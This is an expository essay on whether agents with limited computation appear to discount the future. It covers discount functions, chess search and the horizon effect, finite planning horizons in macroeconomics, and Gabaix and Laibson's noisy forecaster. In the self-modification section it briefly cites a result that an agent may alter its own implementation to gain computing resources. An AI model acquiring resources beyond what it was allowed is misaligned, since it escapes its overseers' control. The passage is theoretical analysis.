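# Whether Agents with Limited Computation Discount the Future

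## What discounting is, and four questions that tell its causes apart

In economics and decision theory, discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it arrives. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 next month discounts the future. So does a learning program whose designer makes each later reward count for slightly less than the one before. In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a program.

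The usual explanation for discounting is preference, meaning that the agent cares less about what comes later. Limited computation could also explain it. Predicting where an action leads in fifty steps takes far more computation than predicting where it leads in two, and an agent without enough computation may ignore outcomes far in the future or get them wrong. Its choices can then look just like those of an agent that doesn't care about distant outcomes. The cause matters in practice because more computing power or better information might remove a limit but wouldn't change a preference.

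### Weights on the future

An agent that does not discount scores a plan by adding up the value it expects at each step:

V = u(0) + u(1) + u(2) + …

Here u(t) is the value that arrives t steps from now, and ten units in step 50 count for exactly as much as ten units today. A discounting agent multiplies each term by a weight before adding:

V = D(0)u(0) + D(1)u(1) + D(2)u(2) + …

D(t) is the discount function, the weight that the agent's choices give to a unit of value arriving after delay t, with D(0) = 1. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed a sum of this kind in 1937. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, but economists adopted the model almost at once (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*).

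Samuelson's weights are exponential. They fall by a constant proportion per step, so that D(t) = γ^t, and the constant γ is the discount factor. A smaller γ means heavier discounting. At γ = 0.95 an outcome loses 5 percent of its remaining weight with every further step of delay. (Economists often quote a discount rate ρ instead, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ); a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5.3 percent.)

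Hyperbolic weights fall fast at first and slowly later. The simplest form is D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α sets the steepness. With α = 0.1, an outcome loses 9 percent of its weight in the first step of delay, but less than 2 percent of its remaining weight between steps 50 and 51. The table gives the present weight of 100 units under each rule.

| Delay in steps | Exponential, γ = 0.95 | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + 0.1t) |
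|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 91 |
| 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 20 | 36 | 33 |
| 50 | 8 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 9 |

The hyperbolic discounter gives the outcome less weight than the other agent does if it comes before about step 24, and more weight if it comes later. At step 100, it gives the outcome about fifteen times as much weight. So which agent cares less about the future depends on the delay.

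The two rules also treat endless plans differently. At γ = 0.95, one unit per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so the agent can compare that stream with other endless streams. The total is infinite without discounting, and also with the hyperbolic weights above, which shrink too slowly for the sum to converge. Designers include γ partly to keep such totals finite, whether or not anyone wants rewards sooner.

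Discount weights also differ in whether they lead an agent to change its mind as time passes. An agent with hyperbolic weights and α = 0.2 per day prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because their discounted values are $15.28 and $14.29. Thirty days later, the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and the agent prefers the $100, because the discounted value of the $110 is only $91.67. An exponential discounter never reverses like this, since one extra day always multiplies the weight by the same γ. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that, of the weights that depend only on the delay, only exponential ones rule out such reversals in every environment.

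Lattimore and Hutter also discuss a cruder rule, which gives full weight to everything within a fixed number of steps, called the agent's planning horizon, and none to anything beyond it. In their example, an agent considers only the present step and the next one, and the reward it can collect grows a little each time it waits. At every step it plans to collect the reward at the next step, but then it postpones again, so it ends with nothing. They point out that game programs that search to a fixed depth use this kind of horizon, though they think it rarely causes serious trouble of this sort in actual games.

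### What a limit on computation can do

A resource-bounded agent has too little computation, memory, data or time to work out all the consequences of its options. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) gives an example in which you are offered $1,000 for saying correctly whether a given number is prime. A wrong answer costs you $1,000, and you may pass and take $1. You have all the information you need to work out the answer, but without a computer most people would pass on all but the easy numbers. Theorists have modelled such agents in two ways. One is to penalize the agent for computing, so that a slow method lowers its final score. The other is to let the agent compute without a penalty but only up to a limit, for instance by allowing it a fixed number of internal states.

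The prime-number game doesn't involve the future. Limited computation affects decisions about the future in particular because the possible consequences of an action multiply with every step. Russek et al. (2025) note that finding the best action in a task with many steps often means searching an exponentially large tree of decisions. With ten options at each step, there are a thousand possible sequences of three steps, a million of six and a trillion of twelve. An agent that searches outward from the present with a fixed amount of computation runs out at some point, and most of what it misses is far in the future.

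A limit on computation can affect how an agent treats a distant outcome in three ways. The agent may leave the outcome unexamined, so that it has no influence on the choice unless a rough stand-in accounts for it. The agent may examine the outcome but estimate it inaccurately. Or the agent may be able to examine the outcome but decide not to because doing so would take too much computation.

Halpern and his co-authors model that last possibility with an agent that must guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. The agent may first read a series of signals, each of which is right more often than not. Reading a signal reduces the payoff by c, so a correct guess after m signals yields 1 − mc. Past a certain point, another signal would reduce the payoff by more than it can be expected to add, so the agent is right to ignore the rest. Neglect of this kind therefore need not be a mistake, at least by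 the standard of bounded optimality, which judges a program by how well it does given the machine it runs on. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* proposes that standard as a definition of what artificial intelligence studies.

Economists have long suggested that people neglect the future because they see it poorly. In 1889 the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk wrote that we may have "inadequate power to imagine" our future wants, or be "not willing to put forth the necessary effort", and that some wants "never come to mind at all". These explanations roughly correspond to inaccurate estimates, the effort of examining outcomes, and outcomes that go unexamined. In 1920 Arthur Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty" that makes future pleasures look smaller than they are.

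### Preference and appearance

Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including doubt about whether it will happen, and reserve "time preference" for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. Pure time preference is stricter, and means caring less about an outcome only because it comes later. Philosophers and economists also call it terminal, fundamental or intrinsic discounting. An agent has a pure time preference if it gives an outcome less weight next year than today, even though the outcome is certain either way and the agent would enjoy it just as much.

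*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) uses the term "as-if discounting" for choices that match those of a discounter but come from an agent with no pure time preference. The paper models a perfectly patient forecaster whose forecasts get noisier the further ahead the events are. Under one assumption about the noise, the forecaster's choices follow the hyperbolic curve. The paper also describes a driver who sees a pothole from far away, mistakes it for a small one, and hits it. Her mistake was about the pothole's size and doesn't imply that she cared less about a future jolt. Whether such neglect should count as discounting is disputed, and the definition of as-if discounting doesn't settle the question.

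The shape of the curve is not enough to tell which kind of neglect an agent has. Suppose an agent has no pure time preference but faces a 5 percent chance of dying at each step, and cares about nothing after its death. It will weigh an outcome t steps away by its chance of living to see it, 0.95^t, which matches the exponential column in the table. An observer who recorded its choices at every delay could not tell it from an agent that prefers things sooner. To tell them apart, the observer has to change something about the agent's situation and see whether the neglect changes too.

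### Four questions

Does the weight on far outcomes rise when the agent gets more computation? Weight here means how strongly the agent's choices respond when a distant outcome becomes one unit better or worse. If the agent neglects far outcomes because its computation is limited, relaxing the limit should generally reduce the neglect. An exponential discounter with more computation will estimate the future more accurately, but it will multiply the better estimates by the same γ^t as before, because those weights are part of its goal. With more computation, an agent may well discover that a particular distant outcome is less attractive than it seemed. That lowers its estimate of the outcome's value without reducing the weight.

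Does the neglect vanish when someone reliably tells the agent the outcome? Neglect that comes from a pure time preference remains, because ignorance didn't cause it. The driver, however, brakes after learning the true size of the pothole. This question can have a different answer from the one about computation. If an agent neglects the future because it lacks evidence, telling it the outcome ends the neglect, but more computation doesn't. For example, no amount of computing reveals how a coin will land next year, but a trustworthy report from next year would.

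An agent can also get help with computation without any news of the outcome. Halpern and his co-authors imagine a secret locked in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits tells the agent nothing about the secret, but it cuts the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. The test works only if the agent takes in the news it is given. Where examination takes effort, taking in news can take effort too, and the agent that stopped reading signals would not read a report that took more effort than it was worth.

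Is the far outcome's value pulled toward zero, or toward some default estimate? A weight between 0 and 1 shrinks good and bad outcomes alike and can never turn a bad one into a good one. An agent with a poor view of the future may instead fall back on its prior, meaning what it believes about a quantity before it has evidence on the particular case. Suppose dinners out are worth 10 units to it on average, and a dinner next year will be worth 4. A pure time preference would lower the dinner's value to 3, or to 1. The agent with the poor view would move its estimate toward 10 and overrate the dinner. A dinner that will be worth −5 may even look pleasant from far enough away. Gabaix and Laibson call it anti-discounting when a good outcome gains perceived value with distance. They also give reasons to expect priors close to zero in many settings, one being that good and bad events are both common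 and roughly cancel. Where the default is zero, the two causes give the same answer to this question. An outcome also counts for zero if the agent never examined it and no stand-in covers it.

Would the agent keep neglecting the future if it could change itself? An agent judges any change to itself by the values it has when it decides. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent with a constant γ will leave its utility function and γ alone if it can rewrite its own program but does so only for a strict gain. By the agent's present γ, no rewritten version could choose better than the present one. Hibbard adds that such an agent may still alter its physical implementation to gain computing resources. So it would keep a pure time preference but might well remove a computational limit.

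The proof does not cover hyperbolic weights. An agent that has them as a pure time preference, and foresees that it will switch to the $100 when the day comes, may pay now to restrict its later choice. It wants to protect its current ranking, which is different from wanting to become patient. Gabaix and Laibson's forecaster shows the same reversals but does not want to bind itself, because it will be better informed when the rewards are closer.

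An agent that wants to remove a limit may fail, because the limit may also make it choose its upgrades badly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) compares agents with different defects, all of them free to rewrite themselves. Agents that optimise perfectly but with the wrong discount factor do not get worse over time. Agents that sometimes pick a suboptimal action can, in the worst case, deteriorate exponentially, because a poor rewrite leaves an agent that is even worse at choosing the next one. The answer to this last question therefore concerns what the agent would aim for, not what it would end up with.

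## A chess program that stops searching after a few moves

Only the result of a chess game counts, and it may be eighty moves away. Winning a pawn sooner rather than later matters only if it helps to win the game. But no program can calculate from the opening to the end of the game, so it has to choose its moves by examining a small part of what could follow. Chess is a convenient first case because its goal is undiscounted and computation is severely limited.

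### How the program picks a move

The program builds a tree with the current position as its root. Each legal move leads to a new position. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 730 million sequences of six plies. The economists Woodford and Xie (2021) point out in *Monetary-Fiscal Interactions* that not even the best players, human or machine, can solve games like this by working back from the end. So the program stops searching at some depth.

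Where the program stops searching, it uses an evaluation function to quickly estimate how good the position is. A crude evaluation function counts material, giving 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. Better ones also account for factors such as king safety, and many recent ones use a neural network. The program then works backward from these estimates, assuming that it will choose the move with the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the one with the lowest. This gives a score to each move available in the current position, and the program plays the move with the highest score.

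A chess program can skip much of the search tree. Suppose it has found that one move keeps material level. It starts on a second move and finds that the first reply wins the program's knight. The second move can score −3 at best, because the opponent can choose that reply, so the program can skip the other replies. This is called alpha-beta pruning. It returns the same score as a full search to the same depth, and in the best case it lets the program search about twice as deep for the same amount of computation. It doesn't make the program neglect the future, since the skipped branches could not have improved its choice.

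Other shortcuts can lead to mistakes. Many programs search unpromising moves less deeply than promising ones, so they may search a strange-looking sacrifice less deeply than a routine capture. A fixed cut-off can also fall in the middle of an exchange. If the last ply is a queen taking a pawn, the material count shows a gain of 1, even if the opponent is about to take the queen. To avoid this, programs check for pending captures before they evaluate a position, and follow any they find past the cut-off until the position settles. This is called quiescence search.

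### Trouble just past the cut-off

The check for quiet positions doesn't catch everything. In 1973 Hans Berliner named the "horizon effect", a mistake that programs make when an important event lies just beyond their search depth.

Suppose a program searches six plies. Its bishop is trapped, and the opponent can capture it at ply 6 after some quiet preparation. The program can push a pawn that the opponent has to capture first, which delays the loss of the bishop to ply 8, beyond the program's search. So the pawn push scores −1, every other move scores −3, and the program gives up the pawn. On the program's next turn, the bishop is again six plies from capture, and the program gives up another pawn if it can. It ends up losing the pawns and the bishop.

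No exponential discounter would give up a pawn at ply 2 to delay the loss of a bishop from ply 6 to ply 8, although the trade looks like extreme impatience. With the bishop valued at 3 points and the pawn at 1, the delay gains 3γ^6 − 3γ^8 and the lost pawn subtracts γ^2. The ratio of gain to loss is 3γ^4(1 − γ^2), which is at most 4/9 for any γ between 0 and 1. The program makes the trade because its weight on the bishop drops from 1 to 0 between ply 6 and ply 8. An observer could therefore rule out exponential discounting in this case from the program's moves alone, but not a fixed planning horizon.

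### Tyler's argument from chess

Around the start of 2011, Tim Tyler, a commenter on the rationality forum LessWrong, used chess programs to argue that limited resources lead agents of all kinds to discount the future. Weak programs, he said, fall for sacrifices and fail to make good ones of their own, as though they valued short-term gains over long-term results. He attributed this to how little of the tree of possible moves they examine. Events past the cut-off typically get no value because the program never reaches them. For instance, a program might promote a pawn at once because it misses the line in which promoting later works out better. More powerful programs search further and give more weight to distant events.

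Another commenter objected that this misdescribes the evaluation function, which should estimate the result of the whole remaining game. To estimate the pleasure in a lifetime, you can't add up only the pleasure in the next few years, or nobody would put up with school for a later income. An agent short of computing power should therefore switch to a less accurate estimate of the whole future that takes less computation, and need not ignore the distant future. The same commenter noted that in some problems the distant future is no harder to compute than the near future. If a go player wins 60 percent of games, a formula gives the expected score in the thousandth game as easily as in the next one.

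Tyler replied that the quick estimates are bad, and that an agent lacks the resources to replace them with better ones. He said that with a million cycles per second, you can't look 150 plies into a game of go, however much you care about what happens there.

The objection was about what an evaluation function is for, and Tyler's reply was about how well functions that need little computation do that job, so both can be right. Tyler and the objector also disagreed about whether the word "discounting" fits, which is a separate question. The remaining question is how much of the program's neglect of the future comes from cutting off the search and how much comes from the estimate.

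### The cut-off and the estimate

Suppose an agent that does not discount must choose between two options. Option A gives 3 points at step 2, and option B gives 10 points at step 6. Neither gives any other points. The agent adds up the points it finds within its search depth and adds an estimate of what comes later.

| Steps searched | Estimate of what comes later | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
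|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | zero | 3 | 0 | A |
| 4 | 5 points for either option | 8 | 5 | A |
| 4 | one-fifth of the true value | 3 | 2 | A |
| 4 | half of the true value | 3 | 5 | B |
| 4 | the true value | 3 | 10 | B |
| 1 | the true value | 3 | 10 | B |
| 6 | none needed | 3 | 10 | B |

A cut-off causes neglect only when the agent's estimate is also poor. With a good enough estimate, the agent takes the 10 points even if it searches only one step.

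A poor estimate need not be zero. In the second row, the agent assumes that 5 points are still to come whichever option it picks, and it chooses exactly as it would with an estimate of zero. What matters is how far the estimate moves when the true outcome changes. Let w be the number of points by which the estimate rises when the distant outcome gets one point better. An agent that searches d steps then has these weights:

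D(t) = 1 for t ≤ d, and D(t) = w for t > d

If the estimate is constant, w = 0, and the agent gives outcomes within its search a weight of 1 and later outcomes a weight of 0, as it would with a fixed planning horizon. If the estimate is perfect, w = 1, and later outcomes get full weight. In the example, the agent switches to option B once w exceeds 0.3. w can also be greater than 1. For instance, an evaluation function that overreacts to the early signs of an attack would give a distant win more weight than a near one.

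More computation helps by raising the search depth d. An outcome that comes within this depth goes from weight w to weight 1. Reliable information about the outcome also helps. For example, endgame tablebases store the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. A program that reaches one of these positions in its search can look up the result and give it full weight, even if the win takes hundreds of moves.

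The agent in the first row would also gain from changing itself, because searching two more steps would bring it 7 extra points by its own undiscounted goal. But nothing it finds in its four-step search indicates this.

### When the depth varies

Real chess programs don't always stop at the same depth, because their time is limited and some positions take longer to search than others. Suppose a program continues after each step with probability 0.7 and assigns the same estimated value to every position where it stops. It then reaches step t with probability 0.7^t. An event at that step gets weight 1 if the search reaches it and 0 if not, so its average weight is 0.7^t. This is an exponential discount function with γ = 0.7, although no single search uses those weights.

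The agent with a random search depth still chooses differently from an exponential discounter. With γ = 0.7, option A is worth 3 × 0.49 = 1.47 and option B is worth 10 × 0.118 = 1.18, so the discounter always picks A. The agent reaches step 6 in about 12 percent of its searches and then picks B. In about 37 percent it finds only the 3 points and picks A. In the other 51 percent it finds neither reward and has to guess. If it is equally likely to guess A or B, it picks B about 37 percent of the time overall. To match the discounter, it would have to average the scores from many searches before choosing.

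The average weights are exponential only if the chance of continuing is always the same. Suppose it is 0.9 in half of all positions and 0.5 in the rest. The average weight then falls by 30 percent in the first step but only by about 10 percent between steps 10 and 11. This slowing decline is much like that of a hyperbolic curve.

### Why programs prefer a quicker mate

Tyler's opponent also pointed out that, under the rules of chess, a win in 5 moves is worth no more than a win in 50. Tyler answered that chess programs do discount in practice, since they prefer mating in 20 moves to mating in 100.

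A chess program's preference for faster checkmates comes from its scoring rule, while its neglect of later moves comes from stopping the search. Programmers commonly score a checkmate as a large number minus the number of plies it takes. If the large number is 10,000, a mate in 20 moves (39 plies) scores 9,961 and a mate in 100 moves (199 plies) scores 9,801. Without the subtraction, all forced mates would score the same, and a program could keep a mate available on every turn without ever delivering it.

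Deeper search does not remove the preference for the quicker mate, because a program that had found both mates with certainty would still play the quicker one. In that sense the preference is a real part of the program's scoring, even though the programmer put it there for a practical reason. It is also very weak. The program will not give up the slow mate for a pawn, because the mate scores far more than any gain in material. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.95 per ply would value that mate at 10,000 × 0.95^199, or about 0.4 points, and would prefer an immediate pawn.

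### Bad estimates with deep search, good ones with none

Deeper search usually makes chess programs stronger, but in some games it makes a program's decisions worse. The computer scientist Dana Nau showed this around 1980, and researchers call the effect search pathology.

Searching deeper can lead a program to worse moves because of the way errors travel up the tree. An evaluation function might score a lost position as won, or the reverse, 10 percent of the time. If the program has two moves and both lose, it will score its own position as won if it misjudges either of them, which happens 19 percent of the time. If both moves win, it will score its position as lost only if it misjudges both, which happens 1 percent of the time. Depending on the game, errors can accumulate faster than they cancel. In the games where Nau found the problem, the value of a position was a poor guide to the values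 of its neighbours. Chess positions a move or two apart tend to resemble each other, which may be why the problem rarely occurs in chess. In a game that has the problem, extra computation gives distant positions more influence on the agent's choice but makes the choice worse.

Chess networks that play without search are the opposite case, with hardly any search depth but very good estimates. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict how good each legal move is. Without explicit search during play, the best network solved hard puzzles and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

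This counts against Tyler's claim that an agent with little computation must make do with bad estimates, because an estimate that takes little computation at the moment of choosing can be very good. But the network's estimates depended on a great deal of earlier computation. Its training data contained 15 billion move values from Stockfish 16, a program that does search, and producing them took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing without parallel machines. The network had in effect stored the results of Stockfish's searches. An agent that had never had that computation, or that met a game with no such data, would have to make do with bad estimates, as Tyler described.

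Later work has strengthened the result. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same set-up but changed how the network learned the move values. On 10,000 puzzles, its network matched a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that ran 400 search simulations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026) tested BT4, a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100, using a single pass through the network per move. This was a small test against one opponent well below grandmaster strength, but the paper also describes BT4 as playing at grandmaster level without search.

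*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which its network finds the only move that leads to a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, and correctly rates the position as drawn. A program that counts material can search such a position very deeply and still rate the stronger side as winning, because failing to find a breakthrough doesn't change the material count. A better way of evaluating positions can therefore correct an error that a much deeper search might not.

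Search is still useful. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls Stockfish 17, which combines alpha-beta search with a neural evaluation, the strongest chess engine. A network "without search" may also look ahead by carrying out something like a short search within a single pass, in which case its real depth is greater than it appears. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* mentions research into lookahead inside an earlier network by the same team.

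### Households that plan like chess programs

Economists have borrowed this design to model people. In *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, Woodford (2018) replaced the usual assumption that people correctly work out all the future effects of a policy. His households and firms look only a limited time ahead, then use a value function learned from experience to judge the situation they expect to reach. This function serves the same purpose as the chess program's evaluation function.

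Woodford (2018), in *Finite Planning Horizons*, writes down the household's problem. With γ for the discount factor (he calls it β), a household that plans k periods ahead chooses its spending to maximise the expected value of

u(0) + γu(1) + … + γ^k u(k) + γ^(k+1) v

Here u(t) is the utility of spending in period t, and v is the learned value of the wealth the household will have left at the end of its plan. The formula represents the household's preference for earlier utility with γ and its limited computation with k, so a household that learned to plan twice as far ahead would have a larger k and the same γ.

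These households save for the years after period k, because v is higher when they have more wealth. But they can miss news about those years, because Woodford and Xie (2019), in *Policy Options at the Zero Lower Bound When Foresight is Limited*, assume that v can't adjust to a shock or policy that people have little experience of. If the government announces a new tax that will start in five years, a household with a horizon of ten quarters goes on valuing its savings as usual. The earlier weight w is zero for that announcement. The household relies on what has been normal, so it values an unusual future, whether good or bad, more like an ordinary one, rather than shrinking that value toward zero.

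Woodford and Xie worked out what this would mean in a financial crisis that pushes interest rates to their lower bound. The slump is milder than in the standard model, because people don't react to the more distant part of it. Even with a ten-year horizon, it is only a bit more than half as deep. Extra government spending also raises output by less. In the standard model, each extra dollar raises output by $2.30, partly because people expect the spending and the higher output to continue. With a horizon of ten quarters, the figure is below one dollar once the extra spending passes a threshold of less than 1 percent of GDP.

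Transfers of borrowed money work the other way. A household that foresees all the taxes needed to repay the debt has no reason to spend the money, but one that misses the taxes beyond its horizon feels richer and spends some of it. In the model, a transfer equal to a full quarter's GDP raises output by only 0.3 percent even when people do not look ahead at all, because they spread the spending over time. The modellers chose the horizon, so all these results show what limited planning could do and don't measure how far ahead real households plan.

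In the model, a central bank can also reduce the neglect without making anyone plan further ahead. Woodford and Xie compare two central banks that both respond to a crisis by keeping interest rates low until prices return to their earlier path. One announces this policy when the crisis starts, while the other has had it as a standing rule for years, so people's value functions already reflect it. Prices and output fall less under the second bank. The difference is considerable when people plan only a few quarters ahead, but minimal when they plan five years ahead or more.

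Telling an agent about a future outcome may not always stop the agent from neglecting it. A chess tablebase gives the program the value of a position, but a household that hears an announcement about interest rates in five years still has to work out what its savings will be worth as a result. If that calculation extends past the household's planning horizon, the household can believe the announcement and still not change its plans.

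## A patient forecaster with a noisy picture of the future

Unlike the chess program, which stopped searching, the forecaster in Gabaix and Laibson's model considers every outcome, however distant. It has no pure time preference, but it knows that its picture of distant outcomes is noisy. It therefore only partly trusts that picture, which is enough to make it choose as if it discounted the future.

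### From a simulation to an estimate

The forecaster wants to know the value u of an event t steps away. It imagines the event and gets a signal s = u + ε, where ε is random noise. The noise averages zero, so the signals are right on average, but they are less accurate for later events. The forecaster also has a prior, based on what it knows about the usual value of such events. Gabaix and Laibson's example is a trip to Philadelphia, which tends to be great in June and much less so in January. Let µ be the average value of such events, P the variance of their values (the average squared distance from µ), and N(t) the variance of the noise at delay t.

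The forecaster has to decide how far to move from µ toward the signal. If it moves a fraction w of the way, its estimate is µ + w(s − µ), and its average squared error is

(1 − w)²P + w²N(t)

The first term is the error from trusting the simulation too little, and the second is the error from letting its noise in. The sum is smallest when w = P/(P + N(t)). This fraction is the model's as-if discount function:

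D(t) = 1/(1 + N(t)/P)

When values and noise both follow normal distributions, as the model assumes, no other way of combining s and µ does better. The noise cancels out over many forecasters looking at the same event, so their average estimate is µ + D(t)(u − µ). If the event became one unit better, the average estimate would rise by D(t) units.

Suppose each step of delay adds the same noise variance, so that N(t) = σ²t. Then D(t) is the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + αt), with α = σ²/P. At α = 0.1, each step adds noise with a tenth of the prior's variance. After ten steps, the noise variance equals the prior's, and the forecaster moves only halfway from µ to its signal. In general, the weight D(t) falls to one half at a delay of 1/α.

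Because α is a ratio, it depends on both the forecaster and the kind of event. An agent that simulates two kinds of event equally well will neglect the future more for the kind that varies less, because the prior is a better guide to those events.

### Distance moves the estimate toward the usual value

If µ = 0, the formula reduces to D(t)u, and an event's estimated value halves at ten steps, as it would for a discounter. The result differs for any other µ. The table gives average estimates at α = 0.1.

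| Delay in steps | Weight D(t) | True value 3, µ = 0 | True value 3, µ = 1 | True value 0.5, µ = 1 | True value −1, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

With µ = 1, the estimate for the event worth 3 falls with distance but never drops below 1. The estimate for the event worth 0.5 rises with distance, and this anti-discounting happens whenever the true value lies between zero and µ. The event worth −1 looks neutral from ten steps away and pleasant from further off. The weight on the true value is the same D(t) in every column, and only the value that the estimate approaches is different.

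Gabaix and Laibson's pothole example shows why the end point matters. A driver loses 2 if she swerves and 4 if she hits the pothole, but the loss from an average pothole is only 1. At her distance, the noise variance is nine times the prior variance, so she gives what she sees a weight of 0.1 and, on average, estimates the loss at 1.3. She stays on course and loses 4. A discounter who saw the pothole perfectly but gave later losses a weight of 0.1 would count the loss as 0.4 and also stay on course. If swerving meant a loss of only 1, the driver with the noisy view would usually swerve, but the discounter would not.

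Gabaix and Laibson give three reasons to think that µ is often close to zero. First, good and bad events roughly balance. Second, events have opportunity costs. Most job offers are worth having in themselves but worth less than waiting for a better one, so their net value is negative. Third, people may judge an event by how far it departs from what they expected, and such departures average zero by construction. These reasons apply better to a varied mix of events than to a familiar kind. For example, someone who likes restaurants has a clearly positive µ for dinners out.

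In an extension of the model, the forecaster also knows how much it enjoys something today, which helps it predict because part of that enjoyment will last. Suppose half of the variance in the value of a dinner comes from lasting taste and half from passing circumstances, such as hunger. If µ = 0 and the delay makes the noise variance equal to the prior variance, the best estimate gives a weight of 0.43 to the simulation and 0.29 to today's value. So a hungry forecaster expects next month's dinner to be better than it will be. Psychologists call this projection bias, though here it comes from using the available evidence sensibly. It becomes a mistake if the forecaster overestimates how long its tastes last.

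### Ten simulations instead of one

Gabaix and Laibson note in a footnote that averaging n simulations divides the noise variance by n. They use this to explain why more intelligent agents might discount less. By the same reasoning, an agent with enough computation to run more simulations would discount less. Averaging ten independent simulations lowers α from 0.1 to 0.01. This raises the weight on an event ten steps away from 0.50 to 0.91, and the delay at which the weight is one half increases from 10 steps to 100.

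The forecaster's reach grows in proportion to its computation because each simulation jumps straight to the event, however far away it is, without working through everything in between. By comparison, in a full search of a chess tree with 30 moves per position, ten times the computation adds less than one ply.

The simulations must be independent, though, and a single agent's simulations may share the same mistaken assumptions. Suppose half of the noise variance is common to all of them. Ten simulations then raise the weight at ten steps only to 0.65, and no number of simulations can raise it above 0.67. De Silva and Thesmar (2021), in *Noise in Expectations*, found a similar pattern in stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings. The consensus contains less noise when more analysts contribute, but some noise remains even with a very large number of them.

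Reliable news has no such limit. If someone the forecaster trusts tells it the value of the event, N(t) drops to zero and the weight is 1, however far off the event is.

### Changing its mind without wanting to be bound

Suppose the forecaster must choose between 10 units and 15 units that arrive ten steps later, with α = 0.1 and µ = 0. If the 10 units are available immediately, it knows their value exactly, and its average estimate of the later reward is 7.5. If it has to decide 20 steps before the early reward, its average estimates are 3.33 for the early reward and 3.75 for the later one. So it leans toward waiting when both rewards are far away and toward the early reward when that one is immediately available, like an agent with hyperbolic preferences.

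The forecaster's actual choice varies with its noise. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10 units, 53 percent of such forecasters pick the 15 units from 20 steps before, and 31 percent pick them when the 10 units are at hand. (Gabaix and Laibson write that all of them would take the early reward at that point, but their own formula for choice probabilities gives 69 percent here.)

Committing in advance would get the forecaster the later reward of 15 units more often, but the forecaster doesn't know the true values, and as far as it can tell, the early reward is just as likely to be the larger one. If the early reward is worth 15 and the later one 10, the forecaster picks correctly 98 percent of the time when it waits until the early reward is at hand, and 65 percent when it commits 20 steps earlier. Averaged over both cases, it gets the larger reward 64 percent of the time by waiting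 and 59 percent by committing.

The forecaster has no reason to restrict its later choices, though it might want a better simulator. An agent with hyperbolic weights as a pure time preference would care more about the restriction than the simulator if it foresaw its own preference reversals.

Gabaix and Laibson extend the result to plans that cover many periods, in which the agent chooses amounts such as how much to save. If the priors average zero, an agent whose noise is zero replans at every step as though maximising the sum of D(τ)u(τ), where τ is the delay from that step. The proof assumes that the agent acts as if it will learn nothing from later simulations. The agent therefore expects to follow its current plan, so it too sees no benefit in committing itself to it.

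### An observer who fits a discount function

Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" to show how badly this could mislead someone who studies the forecaster's choices. He records how often such agents choose an early reward over a later one. He also watches them choose between lotteries that pay out immediately, to learn how much they value each reward. He assumes that they know the value of every reward, discount later ones, and make some random errors. Then he looks for the discount function that best fits their choices.

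Gabaix and Laibson prove that he will recover D(t), scaled so that D(0) = 1, and that no other function fits. With α = 0.1, he concludes that these agents care half as much about what happens in ten steps as about what happens now. He can't discover his mistake by collecting more data of the same kind, because his model and the true one give the same probability for every choice he can record.

The proof sets µ to zero, which Gabaix and Laibson treat as harmless because one can measure every value from µ instead. But an observer who knows which outcomes are worth nothing to the agent may be able to tell the forecaster from an agent that discounts. Suppose µ = 1 and the observer offers 0.5 units now or 0.4 units in ten steps. On average the forecaster estimates the later reward at 0.7, so it usually picks the later reward even though it is smaller. An agent that multiplies later rewards by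 a weight between 0 and 1 would never do that on purpose.

Where µ is zero, Gabaix and Laibson suggest looking at how choices change with experience. Learning about a type of choice reduces a forecaster's noise, so the forecaster should neglect the future less, while a pure time preference should not change. Doubt about whether a reward will arrive can grow or shrink with experience, since a merchant may learn that a customer never pays or that he always does. Researchers have looked for such effects in experiments on people and animals.

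### When the weights are exponential

Gabaix and Laibson show that the forecaster's impatience declines with delay, as it does under hyperbolic weights, whenever the noise variance grows in a straight line or levels off. Exponential weights require something else:

N(t) = P(1/γ^t − 1)

Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions needed for exponential weights "heroic". For weights with γ = 0.95, the noise variance has to be 0.67 times the prior variance at step 10, 12 times at step 50 and 168 times at step 100. If the noise variance instead grows linearly, with α = 0.1, the ratios are 1, 5 and 10.

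The model has a second version in which exponential weights seem more plausible. An event consists of many parts, and the forecaster can, with effort, work out the exact value of each one. It assumes an average value for the parts it skips. If it examines 10 parts out of 20, its estimate moves by half of any change in the event's true value, so D(t) is the share of parts examined. With normal distributions, this version is mathematically equivalent to the one with a noisy signal. Skipping parts and estimating them with noise therefore lead to the same pattern of choices here, although they are quite different faults in a chess program.

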